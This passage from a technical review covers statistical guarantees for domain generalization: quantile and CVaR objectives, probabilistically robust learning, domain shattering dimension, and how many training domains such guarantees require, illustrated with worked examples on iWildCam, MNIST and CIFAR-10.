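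The scenario approach brings both benefits: it leaves out most freak gusts and replaces an infinite list of conditions with a finite one. But it solves a worst-case problem over the sample, so its solution is usually more cautious than the chance constraint requires, and increasingly so as $N$ grows. Engineers can counter this by discarding some of the sampled constraints, which lowers the objective value but takes more data and computation. Under mild technical conditions, the result approaches the exact solution of the chance-constrained problem as the number of discarded constraints increases, according to *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*.

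In domain generalization, the $N$ sampled conditions would correspond to the training domains, and the $d$ settings to the predictor's weights. The bound is informative only if $N$ is well above $d$, so a neural network with ten million weights would need more than ten million training domains. Its loss is also not convex in its weights. The theorem can apply to a linear predictor with a few weights, but not to the networks that researchers train on iWildCam.

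### Smoothed analysis and the simplex method

The simplex method solves linear programs, which minimize a linear function subject to linear constraints. The permitted solutions form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, lowering the function's value until no neighboring corner is better. It is fast in practice, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems with $n$ variables on which a common version visits all $2^n$ corners, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 variables.

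Spielman and Teng (2004), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained the discrepancy. They let an adversary choose any linear program $A$ and then add a little Gaussian noise to the numbers in its constraints. If $T$ is the number of steps and $\sigma$ the size of the noise, the quantity of interest is

$$\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[T(A+\sigma G)\big],$$

where $G$ is the random noise. They proved that, for one version of the simplex method, this quantity grows only polynomially with the number of variables, the number of constraints and $1/\sigma$. Slow problems exist, but they are so isolated that a small random change to one of them almost always produces a fast problem.

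The randomness here differs from that of a meta-distribution because Spielman and Teng kept the maximum over all problems and averaged only over a small neighborhood of each. They therefore needed no assumption about which linear programs people tend to solve. The simplex method still finds the best solution to every problem, including those it solves slowly, and only the claim about its running time is probabilistic.

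Smoothed analysis is therefore weak support for tolerating errors in some domains. It mainly shows that randomness helps when the bad cases are isolated, and some bad domains are not isolated. If a camera has reversed labels, for example, slightly changing its lighting or angle gives another camera with reversed labels, and a predictor fails on both.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

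A closer precedent comes from machine learning itself. A network that classifies an image correctly can often be made to fail by a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training prepares for this by minimizing the loss under the worst permitted change $v$ to each input:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\;\ell\big(f(X+v),Y\big)\Big].$$

At the other extreme, training on random changes replaces the maximum with an average. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair et al., 2021) connects the two with the expression $\big(\mathbb{E}_v[\ell^{\,q}]\big)^{1/q}$, which equals the average loss at $q=1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows. For a network with ordinary training on MNIST handwritten digits, the value was 0.043 at $q=1$, 1.42 at $q=100$ and 4.46 at $q=1000$, while a direct search for the worst change found a loss of 11.65. After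 adversarial training, the four numbers were 0.039, 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27.

This intermediate objective takes a lot of computation. For large $q$, rare changes with a high loss dominate the average, and random sampling seldom finds them. With 2,000 random samples at $q=100$, the estimate for the ordinary network was 0.25, far below the 1.42 that Rice and colleagues obtained by steering samples toward high losses. Steering takes many steps per image, which made training difficult on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. $q$ also has no obvious meaning for a user who has to choose it.

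Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a quantile instead. They draw the change $v$ at random from the permitted set and ignore a share $\rho$ of the changes, those with the highest loss:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[t_\rho(X,Y)\big],\qquad t_\rho(x,y)=\inf\Big\{t:\Pr_{v}\big\{\ell(f(x+v),y)>t\big\}\le\rho\Big\}.$$

If the loss counts errors, an image counts as an error when the network misclassifies it under more than a share $\rho$ of the changes. The tolerance $\rho$ corresponds to $1-\alpha$ in the objective for domains. But the objective here takes the quantile separately for each image, before averaging. The researchers also chose the distribution of changes and can sample from it on a computer as often as they like, whereas they can't draw new hospitals from $Q$ this way.

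In theory, the relaxation removes nearly all the conservatism. Robey and colleagues study a linear classifier for two normally distributed classes, where $v$ can be any change of length at most $r$ to an input of $k$ numbers. The worst change moves the input a distance $r$ straight toward the boundary between the classes. With a tolerance of $\rho$, the distance that matters is only about

$$\frac{r\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

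A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. At $\rho=0.01$ and $k=3072$, the distance is about $0.04r$, so protection against 99 percent of the changes reduces accuracy no more than worst-case protection against changes one twenty-fourth as long. This is because, with so many dimensions, nearly every random change is almost perpendicular to the harmful direction. Guarantees over cameras lack this advantage. If a tenth of the cameras take mostly night photographs, a guarantee at $\alpha=0.95$ must still cover at least half of those night cameras.

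The table gives their main results on CIFAR-10, all from 2022. Each color value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. PGD and DALE are two forms of adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Share of images correct under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
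| DALE | 84.83 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The relaxed method keeps almost all of ERM's accuracy on unchanged images and does best on random changes. Its lead over DALE in the third column is 5.65 points, although the paper's text gives it as more than six. Against an attacker who searches for the worst change, its accuracy is below 1 percent, slightly lower than ERM's. The tradeoff looks poor on MNIST, where the relaxed method scores 98.54 percent on random changes and PGD scores 98.34, but under attack the relaxed method's accuracy is 26.03 percent and PGD's is 94.45. Which column matters depends on whether the changes come from sensor noise or from an attacker.

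Two details of the experiments weaken the link between the theory and these figures. First, the researchers tested each MNIST image with only 100 random changes. An image that the network misclassifies for 2 percent of all possible changes still has about a 40 percent chance of passing a 99 percent test of this size. Second, the tolerance $\rho$ used in training differed from the one used in testing. Robey and colleagues chose the training value by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, although a share cannot exceed 1. Larger values tended to give better results even under the strict 99 percent test, and they suspect that training is unstable at small values. A user who wants 99 percent protection therefore cannot simply set $\rho$ to 0.01.

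### Does the relaxation reduce the data needed?

A problem can be difficult because learning requires many examples or because the computation takes too long once the examples are there. Robey and colleagues address the number of examples with a comparison. For any threshold $\rho_0$ below 1/2, they construct a class of predictors for which estimating the best achievable risk to within $\eta$ takes a number of examples proportional to

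$$\frac{\log_2(1/\rho_0)}{\eta^2}\;\text{ if }\rho=0,\qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\eta^2}\;\text{ if }\rho_0\le\rho\le1-\rho_0 .$$

They describe the saving as exponential. For a threshold of one in a million, however, the factor $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ is only about 20.

The comparison also depends on a specially constructed class of predictors. The construction uses $m$ inputs that are far apart, each surrounded by its own set of permitted changes. Every predictor in the class gives label 1 almost everywhere but has tiny patches with label 0 near some of the inputs. An adversary can find any patch, however small. For every subset of the $m$ inputs, some predictor fails on exactly that subset, so the class is very flexible against an adversary and requires many examples to learn. If the tolerance is at least $\rho_0$, the patches are too small to count. All the predictors then have the same loss on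 every example, so learning is easy.

Later work showed that relaxing the worst case does not always make up for a shortage of data. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) prove that for every tolerance $\rho$ below 1, there is a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss. (A proper learner always returns a predictor from the class, as ordinary training does.) In their construction, the patches are large enough to exceed the tolerance. For any sample size, there is a data distribution on which some predictor in the class has no robust errors, yet the learner's choice has an error rate above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

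The difficulty comes from the sharp cutoff at $\rho$, and Raman and colleagues give two ways around it. One is to penalize each example in proportion to the share of changes that cause an error, up to a maximum penalty at $\rho$. ERM with this graded loss succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension. The other is to keep the cutoff but compare the learner with the best predictor at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*<\rho$. The number of examples needed then grows with $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $\rho=0.05$ and $\rho^*=0.01$, this factor is 625. The bound on quantile risk over domains has similar slack, since it turns an estimate at level $\alpha$ into a guarantee at the lower level $\alpha-\varepsilon_2$.

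### Why a quantile can be harder to minimize than a maximum

Adversarial training is computationally difficult partly because it requires finding the worst of infinitely many changes to an image, which is a hard search problem when the model is a neural network. Sampling avoids this search. A learner with a few dozen training domains does not need it either, because it can compute the risk on each domain and take the largest.

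Replacing the maximum with a quantile can make the optimization harder. Suppose a predictor has one adjustable number $x$, and there are two equally likely domains with risks $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$. The larger risk is $(|x|+1)^2$, which is convex and has a single minimum at $x=0$. The 0.5-quantile is the smaller risk, $(|x|-1)^2$, which has two minima, at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, with a peak between them at $x=0$. Gradient descent with small steps therefore reaches $x=1$ if it starts at $0.3$, but $x=-1$ if it starts at $-0.3$.

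The maximum of convex functions is always convex, because a line segment that lies above each function also lies above their maximum. Minimizing a quantile allows high risk on some domains, and each choice of those domains can produce its own local minimum. In the example both minima are equally good, but in general one may be much better than the others, and a downhill search can get stuck in a poor one.

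With $m$ equally likely training domains, a learner could in principle solve one convex worst-case problem for each set of domains it might leave out, then keep the best result. With 20 domains and $\alpha=0.9$, it can leave out two, which gives 190 problems. With 100 domains it can leave out ten, which gives about 17 trillion. Better search methods help, but the overall problem lacks the convexity that makes the worst-case problem easy to solve.

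### Conditional value at risk

Finance met the same obstacle with the value at risk, its name for the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proposed minimizing the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. For domains, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average risk over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of domains. They showed that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\min_{c}\;\Big\{c+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[\max(R^e(f)-c,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

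Setting $c$ to the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk minimizes the expression. The expression then equals the quantile plus the average amount by which the risk in the worst domains exceeds it.

Predictor A from the first section has risks of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80 in five equally likely domains. At $\alpha=0.6$, the worst 40 percent are the last two domains, so CVaR is their average, 0.525. The formula gives the same result with $c=0.25$, since only the last domain exceeds this cutoff, by 0.55, and $0.25+(0.2\times0.55)/0.4=0.525$. Predictor B's two highest risks are 0.41 and 0.42, so its CVaR is 0.415. B therefore has the lower CVaR, but A has the lower 0.6-quantile, 0.20 compared with 0.40 for B.

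If the risk in every domain is convex in the predictor's weights, the expression in braces is jointly convex in the weights and $c$, so CVaR is convex in the weights. CVaR is also never below the quantile, because it averages risks that are all at or above the quantile. A predictor with a CVaR of at most 0.2 at level 0.9 therefore has a risk of at most 0.2 in at least 90 percent of domains. Robey and colleagues cite a result by Nemirovski and Shapiro that no convex upper bound on the quantile is tighter than CVaR.

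The tightest convex bound can still be loose. In the example with two domains, CVaR at level 0.5 is the average over the worse half, which is just the worse domain. CVaR therefore equals the worst-case objective here, so replacing the quantile with it restores a single minimum, at $x=0$. At $x=1$, the 0.5-quantile is 0 but CVaR is 4.

CVaR is also a form of DRO. For a list of domains with probabilities $p_e$,

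$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\max_{q}\;\sum_e q_eR^e(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_e\le\frac{p_e}{1-\alpha},\quad\sum_e q_e=1 .$$

An adversary chooses new probabilities $q_e$ for the domains but cannot make any domain more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as common as before. The adversary does best by giving the highest permitted probability to the domain with the highest risk, then to the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting expected risk is the average risk over the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of domains. For predictor A at $\alpha=0.6$, the limit is $0.2/0.4=0.5$ per domain, so the adversary puts half the probability on the domain with risk 0.80 and half on the one with risk 0.25.

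This form shows that CVaR lies between two methods from earlier sections. At $\alpha=0$, the adversary cannot change the domain probabilities, so the objective is the average risk. With $m$ equally likely training domains and $\alpha\ge1-1/m$, the adversary can put all the probability on one domain, so the objective is the same as GroupDRO's. With 20 domains, this happens when $\alpha\ge0.95$.

The dual form shows that CVaR at $\alpha=0.9$ also bounds the average risk when future domains come from a different meta-distribution, provided no kind of domain becomes more than ten times as common. The quantile lacks this guarantee. For example, predictor A's 0.8-quantile of 0.25 would no longer apply if its failing domain became more common.

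The drawback of CVaR is extra caution, because it depends on how bad the worst domains are and not only on how many there are. In the regression model from the previous section, which predicts animal numbers from vegetation and tracks, the risk was $2(1-b)^2+b^2s$, where $b$ is the weight on tracks and $s$ is the noise in them. Because this risk is linear in $s$, CVaR replaces the quantile $s_\alpha$ with the average of $s$ over the noisiest sites. At $\alpha=0.9$, this average is 6.42, while the quantile is 3.60.

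| Objective at $\alpha=0.9$ | Weight on tracks | Risk at $s=1$ | Risk at $s=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0.357 | 0.95 | 13.6 |
| CVaR | 0.238 | 1.22 | 6.8 |

The CVaR predictor is the one the quantile objective would choose at $\alpha\approx0.97$. An ecologist who asked for protection at 90 percent of sites would instead get a predictor suited to about 97 percent, and its risk at the median site would be more than a quarter higher.

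For neural networks, the risk is not convex in the weights, so CVaR no longer guarantees a single minimum, but it can still be easier to train with than the quantile. Robey and colleagues minimize CVaR instead of the quantile in their experiments. For each image, they draw 20 random changes, adjust the cutoff $c$ over several small steps, and then update the network using only the changes whose loss exceeds $c$. Finding $c$ remains a convex problem in one variable for any network. If the method were applied to domains, each update would use every training domain whose risk exceeds the cutoff, whereas the quantile of a finite list of risks generally depends on a single domain at a time.

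## How many training domains the guarantee needs

A guarantee at level $\alpha$ applies to unseen domains, so the number of sampled domains limits how high $\alpha$ can be. This limit is easiest to calculate for a single predictor that is already trained.

### Testing a finished predictor

Suppose a team tests its finished predictor at $m$ fresh cameras, which are independent draws from the meta-distribution and played no part in training. Suppose also that each camera supplies enough labeled photographs for the team to know the risk there exactly. The predictor's true $\alpha$-quantile is an unknown number $q$. By the definition of a quantile, the risk at a new camera is below $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the risks at all $m$ cameras are below $q$ with probability at most $\alpha^m$. In every other case the largest observed risk is at least $q$, and therefore

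$$\Pr\Big\{\max_{i\le m}R^{e_i}(f)\;\ge\;F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha)\Big\}\;\ge\;1-\alpha^m .$$

The team can use the largest observed risk as its threshold, with confidence $1-\alpha^m$.

| Level $\alpha$ | Fresh domains for 95% confidence | Fresh domains for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the share of cameras the guarantee covers from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about ten times as many training cameras, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more.

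Conversely, $m$ domains support a level of at most $0.05^{1/m}$ at 95 percent confidence. For four domains this is about 0.47, so the threshold covers slightly less than half of all domains. Datasets with so few domains are common. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang counted the domains in DomainBed, a standard collection of seven benchmark datasets. No dataset has more than six domains, and four of the seven have exactly four. A researcher who trains on three domains and tests on the fourth has only one fresh domain, which supports a level of 0.05.

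No other calculation can give the guarantee with fewer domains unless it assumes something about the risk distribution. Suppose a predictor is always right at slightly less than 90 percent of cameras and always wrong at the rest. The probability that a test at 28 cameras shows no errors is then about 0.052. A team that took an error-free test as evidence that the 0.9-quantile of risk is below 1 would be wrong more often than the 5 percent that 95 percent confidence allows.

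With more cameras, the team can discard the highest risks and report a lower threshold. The second-largest of 46 risks also bounds the 0.9-quantile with 95 percent confidence, and so does the third-largest of 61. The failure probability is the same sum as in the scenario approach, with the rank of the risk in place of the number of settings, which is why the drone with three settings also needed 61 sampled conditions.

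Taking more photographs per camera does not change these numbers. Four cameras with a million photographs each give only 34 percent confidence at $\alpha=0.9$, because four draws have a 0.66 probability of missing a kind of camera that makes up a tenth of the population.

The number of photographs affects how accurately the team can measure the risk at each camera. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 5,757 labeled photographs from a camera, the estimated error rate is at most 0.02 below the true rate with 99 percent probability. Only the estimate for the camera with the highest true risk has to be this accurate, because the largest estimate is at least as high as that one. After 29 cameras, the team can therefore add 0.02 to the largest estimate and keep at least 94 percent confidence. With 194 photographs per camera, the median for iWildCam, it would have to add 0.11.

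### When the learner chooses the predictor

The calculation fails if the team picks the predictor after seeing its risks at the same cameras. Suppose the team has 1,000 predictors, each of which is always wrong at 15 percent of cameras and always right elsewhere, and that the predictors fail independently. Each has about a 0.9 percent chance of making no errors at 29 cameras, so about nine of them will make none. If the team chooses one of these nine, it will report a threshold of 0, even though the 0.9-quantile of that predictor's risk is 1.

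A finite list of predictors needs only moderately more domains. Adding up the failure probabilities of all 1,000 predictors gives $1000\times0.9^m$, which falls below 0.05 at $m=94$. A million predictors need 160 domains. But a neural network can represent infinitely many predictors, so this sum is no longer useful.

Eastwood and colleagues seek a bound that holds for a whole class at once. Their theorem, stated earlier, allows errors of $\varepsilon_1$ in the risk and $\varepsilon_2$ in the level. The error $\varepsilon_1$ comes from estimating the risk within each training domain, and ordinary learning theory gives a bound on it. The estimates must be accurate in all $m$ domains simultaneously, so the requirement on each becomes slightly stricter as $m$ grows.

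The error $\varepsilon_2$ comes from sampling only some of the domains. For one fixed predictor, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with probability at least $1-2e^{-2m\varepsilon_2^2}$, that the share of observed risks at or below a threshold is within $\varepsilon_2$ of the true share for all thresholds at once. For $\varepsilon_2=0.05$ and 95 percent confidence, this requires 738 domains. That is far more than 29, but the result covers every level $\alpha$ simultaneously.

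To extend the inequality to a class, Eastwood and colleagues replace the estimated risk distributions with a finite list of $K$ representative ones and multiply the failure probability accordingly. The sampling of domains then contributes a failure probability of at most

$$8K\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/64}$$

when the estimator is a kernel density estimate, which replaces each observed risk with a smooth bump. Smoothing keeps $K$ finite but distorts the distribution a little, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the sum of $\varepsilon$ and this distortion. The constants are very loose. Even with $K=1$ and no distortion, $\varepsilon=0.05$ takes about 130,000 domains. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many domains, and argue that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the predictor is, though less precisely.

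The theorem also has a gap, because $K$ counts the possible risk distributions and ignores which domains a predictor fails on. Suppose each camera takes one photograph, no two photographs are the same, and for every finite set of cameras the class contains a predictor that is right at those cameras and wrong at all others. Whatever cameras the team samples, some predictor has an observed risk of 0 at all of them and a true risk of 1 at practically every other camera. Yet each observed risk is 0 or 1, so a short list of distributions represents all the possibilities, and the formula gives a failure probability that approaches zero as $m$ grows. The proof applies a union bound as if predictors with the same risk distribution were interchangeable, although they may fail at different cameras. The theorem therefore needs a further condition that limits how much the set of domains where a predictor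 fails can vary across the class.

### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues measure exactly this freedom. Let $t$ be the highest acceptable risk and $\eta$ a margin below it. (Their paper writes $\alpha$ for the margin, which is unrelated to the quantile level.) A class of predictors shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some predictor in the class has

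- a risk below $t-\eta$ in every domain of one group, and
- a risk above $t$ in every domain of the other.

The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of domains that the class shatters. To shatter three cameras, a class needs at least eight predictors, one for each combination of successes and failures. Good performance at some cameras in a shattered set is no evidence about performance at the others.

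The dimension $d$ depends on the predictors and the domains together. If every predictor in the class has an acceptable risk in every domain, $d$ is 0, however flexible the class is. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, allows a different threshold for each domain, so it can be large even in this case. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by fixing one threshold for all domains.

Their algorithm, min-max ERM, chooses the predictor whose largest estimated risk over the training domains is smallest. This is the GroupDRO objective with each training domain as a group. Suppose that the learner knows every risk in the training domains to within $\varepsilon$, and that some predictor in the class has a risk of at most $t-\eta-2\varepsilon$ in every domain that can occur. Then, with confidence $1-\delta$, the chosen predictor $\hat f$ satisfies

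$$\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big\{R^e(\hat f)>t\big\}\;\le\;C\,\frac{d\log^2 m+\log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $C$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. To protect a share $\alpha$ of the domains, the number of training domains must therefore grow roughly in proportion to $d/(1-\alpha)$. A learner can estimate the risks to within $\varepsilon$ from a number of examples per domain that grows with the VC dimension of the class and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

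The theorem extends GroupDRO's guarantee beyond mixtures of the training domains. As in the scenario approach, solving a worst-case problem on a sample yields a probabilistic guarantee for the population. But the theorem does not require convexity, and it uses $d$ in place of the number of adjustable weights.

The proof has four steps.

1. Let $f^*$ be the predictor that does well everywhere. Its estimated risk in each training domain is below $t-\eta-\varepsilon$. The largest estimated risk of $\hat f$ cannot be higher than that of $f^*$, so the true risk of $\hat f$ is below $t-\eta$ in every training domain.
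2. Call a predictor good in a domain if its risk there is below $t-\eta$, bad if the risk is above $t$, and undecided in between. It remains to show that a predictor that is good in all $m$ training domains is unlikely to be bad in more than a share $\gamma$ of the population.
3. Imagine a second sample of $m$ domains. A predictor that is bad in more than a share $\gamma$ of the population will, with probability at least 1/2, be bad in more than $\gamma m/2$ of these. Now pool the two samples and divide them again at random. The chance that none of the bad domains falls in the training half is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^m$.
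4. Multiply this chance by the number of different patterns of good and bad that the class can produce on the $2m$ domains. A lemma by Alon and colleagues shows that about $(2m)^{d\log(2m)}$ patterns are enough, up to a constant in the exponent, if each undecided entry may count as either good or bad. The product is small once $\gamma$ reaches the bound in the theorem, and the squared logarithm comes from the exponent of this count.

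Pooled ERM has no such guarantee. For example, a class might contain two predictors, one with an error of 0.3 in every domain and another with an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the rest. The second has the lower average error, 0.25, so with enough data ERM selects it, and its error exceeds a threshold of 0.3 in half of all domains. More training domains make this choice more certain. Min-max ERM selects the first predictor if the second has an error of 0.5 in at least one training domain, which happens with 97 percent probability in a sample of five.

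The theorem is restricted to cases where some predictor does well in every domain. In the example of the impala and the peccary, no predictor has a worst-case risk below 0.20, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a lower threshold. It also does not cover a learner that gives up on a few hopeless domains to do better elsewhere, and allowing this is the main attraction of a quantile objective. Dwork and colleagues add that $d$ is generally hard to compute. A team can run min-max ERM without knowing $d$, $t$ or $\eta$, but then it cannot tell how many domains it needs.

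### How close the bound is to the best possible

A matching lower bound cannot hold for every family of domains. If no two domains share any inputs, a learner that knows the family can work out the best predictor for all of them without any training domains, even if the dimension is large. Dwork and colleagues therefore prove their lower bound for a slightly larger family, using a form of the label-flip argument.

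The construction starts with $d$ domains that the class shatters and adds one easy domain, in which every predictor in the class is always right. It also adds a mirror domain for each shattered domain. A share $\lambda=(t-\eta)/(1-t)$ of the mirror domain consists of the original domain's examples with reversed labels, and the rest comes from the easy domain. A predictor from the class with risk $r$ in the original domain therefore has risk $\lambda(1-r)$ in the mirror domain. For $t=0.3$ and $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 2/7, and every predictor has a risk of at least 2/9 in at least one of the two domains. Adding the easy and mirror domains does not raise the dimension.

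For each pair, a coin flip selects either the original or its mirror image as the domain that can occur. The meta-distribution gives most of its probability to the easy domain and divides the rest equally among the $d$ selected domains. Because the class shatters the originals, some predictor has a risk below $t-\eta$ in all the selected domains. But most of the learner's training domains are copies of the easy one, and for any pair it has not sampled, it can only guess which version occurs.

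Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee a share of failing domains below the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/m$. The proof gives an explicit lower bound of $d/(16m)$ on this share, so with $d=100$ and a tolerated share of 1 percent, every learner needs at least 625 domains. Apart from constants, the lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of $\log^2 m$ and apply to slightly different thresholds. In the example, the lower bound applies to thresholds just under 2/9 and the upper bound to a threshold of 0.3.

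### Flexible classes and similar domains

Dwork and colleagues prove that a class with VC dimension $v$ has domain shattering dimension $d$ at most on the order of $v\log(1/\eta)$, whatever the domains are. Every class that is learnable from a single domain in the ordinary sense is therefore also learnable in this setting, provided it contains a predictor that does well on every domain.

The dimension can exceed $v$. For example, the class of predictors that give label 1 to every number at or above a cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. If the true labels alternate along the line, moving the cutoff one step at a time makes the risk alternate between slightly above and slightly below 0.3. Dwork and colleagues construct domains in which the risk alternates at different cutoffs, much as the digits of a binary counter change at different rates. With $k$ domains, $2^k$ cutoffs then produce every combination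 of successes and failures. The more often the risk alternates, the smaller each change must be, so a positive margin limits $k$. Their construction shatters four domains at a margin of 0.01 and seven at a margin of 0.001.

The dimension $d$ is small when the domains are similar. The distance between two domains is the largest difference in risk for any predictor whose risk is at most $t$ in at least one of them. If every domain in the family lies within $\eta/2$ of one of $N$ reference domains, $d$ is at most $N$. Two domains within $\eta/2$ of the same reference cannot both belong to a shattered set, because no predictor can be good in one and bad in the other.

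Dwork and colleagues contrast this with a 2020 method by Deng and colleagues, whose guarantee for unseen domains requires the training domains to cover the family. A random sample is less likely to cover the whole family than most of it. If there are 100 equally common types of camera, a random sample needs about 760 cameras to include every type with 95 percent confidence, but only 230 to include 90 percent of the types on average. If one type makes up one camera in ten thousand, the sample needs about 30,000 cameras to include that type with 95 percent confidence. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee can leave such a type uncovered because it allows failure in a small share of domains.

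### An infinite dimension for linear predictors

Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They study predictors that may answer with a set of labels, such as "impala or peccary", and measure the loss in a domain by the label that the predictor misses most often:

$$\max_y\;P_e\big(y\notin h(X)\,\big|\,Y=y\big).$$

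A domain counts as a failure if this number reaches a threshold. As before, the class shatters a set of domains if it can produce every combination of successes and failures on them, but no margin is required here. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove that the observed share of failures approaches the true share, uniformly over the class and for every meta-distribution, if and only if the dimension based on this form of shattering is finite.

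For linear predictors, which use one linear classifier per label, the dimension is at most twice the number of labels when there is one input, and infinite at every threshold between 0 and 1 when there are two or more. Linear classifiers have a finite VC dimension, so their domain shattering dimension is finite by Dwork and colleagues' theorem.

The main difference is the margin. If the examples of one label lie on a circle, a straight line cuts off an arc, and the classifier misses the examples on it. As an arc of fixed length slides around the circle, the miss rate can rise and fall as often as we like if the density of examples varies in the right way. The density can differ between domains, so sliding the arc can produce every combination of miss rates just above and just below the threshold. Without a margin, all these differences count, even though they may be tiny. With a margin, only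 changes larger than $\eta$ count, and the dimension is finite.

The losses explain the results for one input. Moving a cutoff in one direction can only increase the number of missed examples of a label, so the miss rate crosses the threshold once. Dwork and colleagues also count examples that wrongly receive the label, so their error can rise and fall many times as the cutoff moves, and their dimension for cutoffs grows without limit as the margin shrinks.

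| | Errors that count | Margin | One input | Two or more inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | Both kinds of wrong label | $\eta>0$ | Up to the order of $\log(1/\eta)$ for cutoffs | At most the order of $v\log(1/\eta)$ |
| Tsibulsky and colleagues | Missed labels only | None | At most twice the number of labels | Infinite |

A set-valued predictor that lists every label never misses one, so a predictor that succeeds in every domain always exists, although it is useless. Dwork and colleagues, by contrast, have to assume that a good predictor exists. But set-valued answers do not cause the infinite dimension. Missing a label is an ordinary classification error among the examples with that label, so Dwork and colleagues' bound applies to each label's classifier separately once there is a margin.

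Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a finite number of domains without a margin by restricting the domains. They assume that the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution in every domain. Its mean may change freely from one domain to the next, but its covariance matrix may change only by a scale factor. For $p$ inputs and $k$ labels, a number of training domains of the order of

$$\frac{k^2\big(p+\log(k/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

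is then enough to ensure that any linear predictor that succeeds in all of them fails in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new domains. With the 182 labels of iWildCam, the factor $k^2$ alone is 33,124, so the result is useful mainly for tasks with few labels.

### What bounds on the average risk add

Even a guarantee on the average risk requires many domains. Wang and colleagues prove this with a construction in which all domains share the same $N$ inputs, and a biased coin flip determines each input's label in each domain. Even unlimited examples from one domain reveal only one flip per input. Suppose a blurred animal is an impala at 55 percent of cameras and a peccary at the rest, or the other way around. A million photographs from one camera then give only as much information as one flip of a slightly biased coin, and it takes about 270 cameras to identify the more common animal with 95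 percent confidence.

For the hardest meta-distribution of this kind, the average error of any learner exceeds the best possible by at least

$$c\,\min\Big\{\frac{N-1}{mh},\;\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{m}}\Big\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $h$ is a lower limit on the bias of the coins, from 0 for fair coins to 1 for coins that always land the same way. When $h$ is small, reducing the excess error to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of domains proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

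Wang and colleagues also tested how accuracy depends on the number of domains, using a version of Colored MNIST where the color matches the label with a different random probability in each training domain. The accuracy of ERM rose from 67.0 percent with 4 domains to 72.3 percent with 10 and 74.4 percent with 192, and GroupDRO's results were almost identical. A predictor that uses only shape can reach at most 75 percent. In the test domain, the color matched the label with probability 0.5, in the middle of the training range, so this experiment does not show that more domains help with a shift outside that range. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results on existing benchmarks to a lack of domains. Their theorem is consistent with that explanation but cannot prove it, because it concerns the hardest meta-distribution, not the one behind any particular benchmark.

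*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) proves that the average risk is at most the training loss plus terms for the complexity of the model class and for sampling error. One of these terms, $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, depends only on the number of domains $m$ and the confidence level. At 95 percent confidence, it is 0.28 for the 243 training cameras of iWildCam, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 7,900 cameras.

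Li and colleagues then turn the average into a bound for most individual domains, using Cantelli's inequality. If the predictor's risk has mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ across domains, then with probability at least $\alpha$ over the draw of a new domain,

$$R^e(f)\;\le\;\mu_f+\sigma_f\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} .$$

The multiple of $\sigma_f$ is 3 at $\alpha=0.9$ and about 10 at 0.99, compared with 1.28 and 2.33 if the risks are normally distributed. The first two multiples are larger because they cover every possible risk distribution.

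A learner rarely knows $\sigma_f$, so Li and colleagues replace the variance with an upper bound $A$ on the average risk. This substitution is valid when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound becomes $A+\sqrt{\alpha A/(1-\alpha)}$, which is 0.31 when $A=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.9$. Markov's inequality gives 0.10 from the same information, and its bound is at least as tight whenever either bound is below 1. Cantelli's inequality is therefore useful only with separate evidence that the risks vary little.

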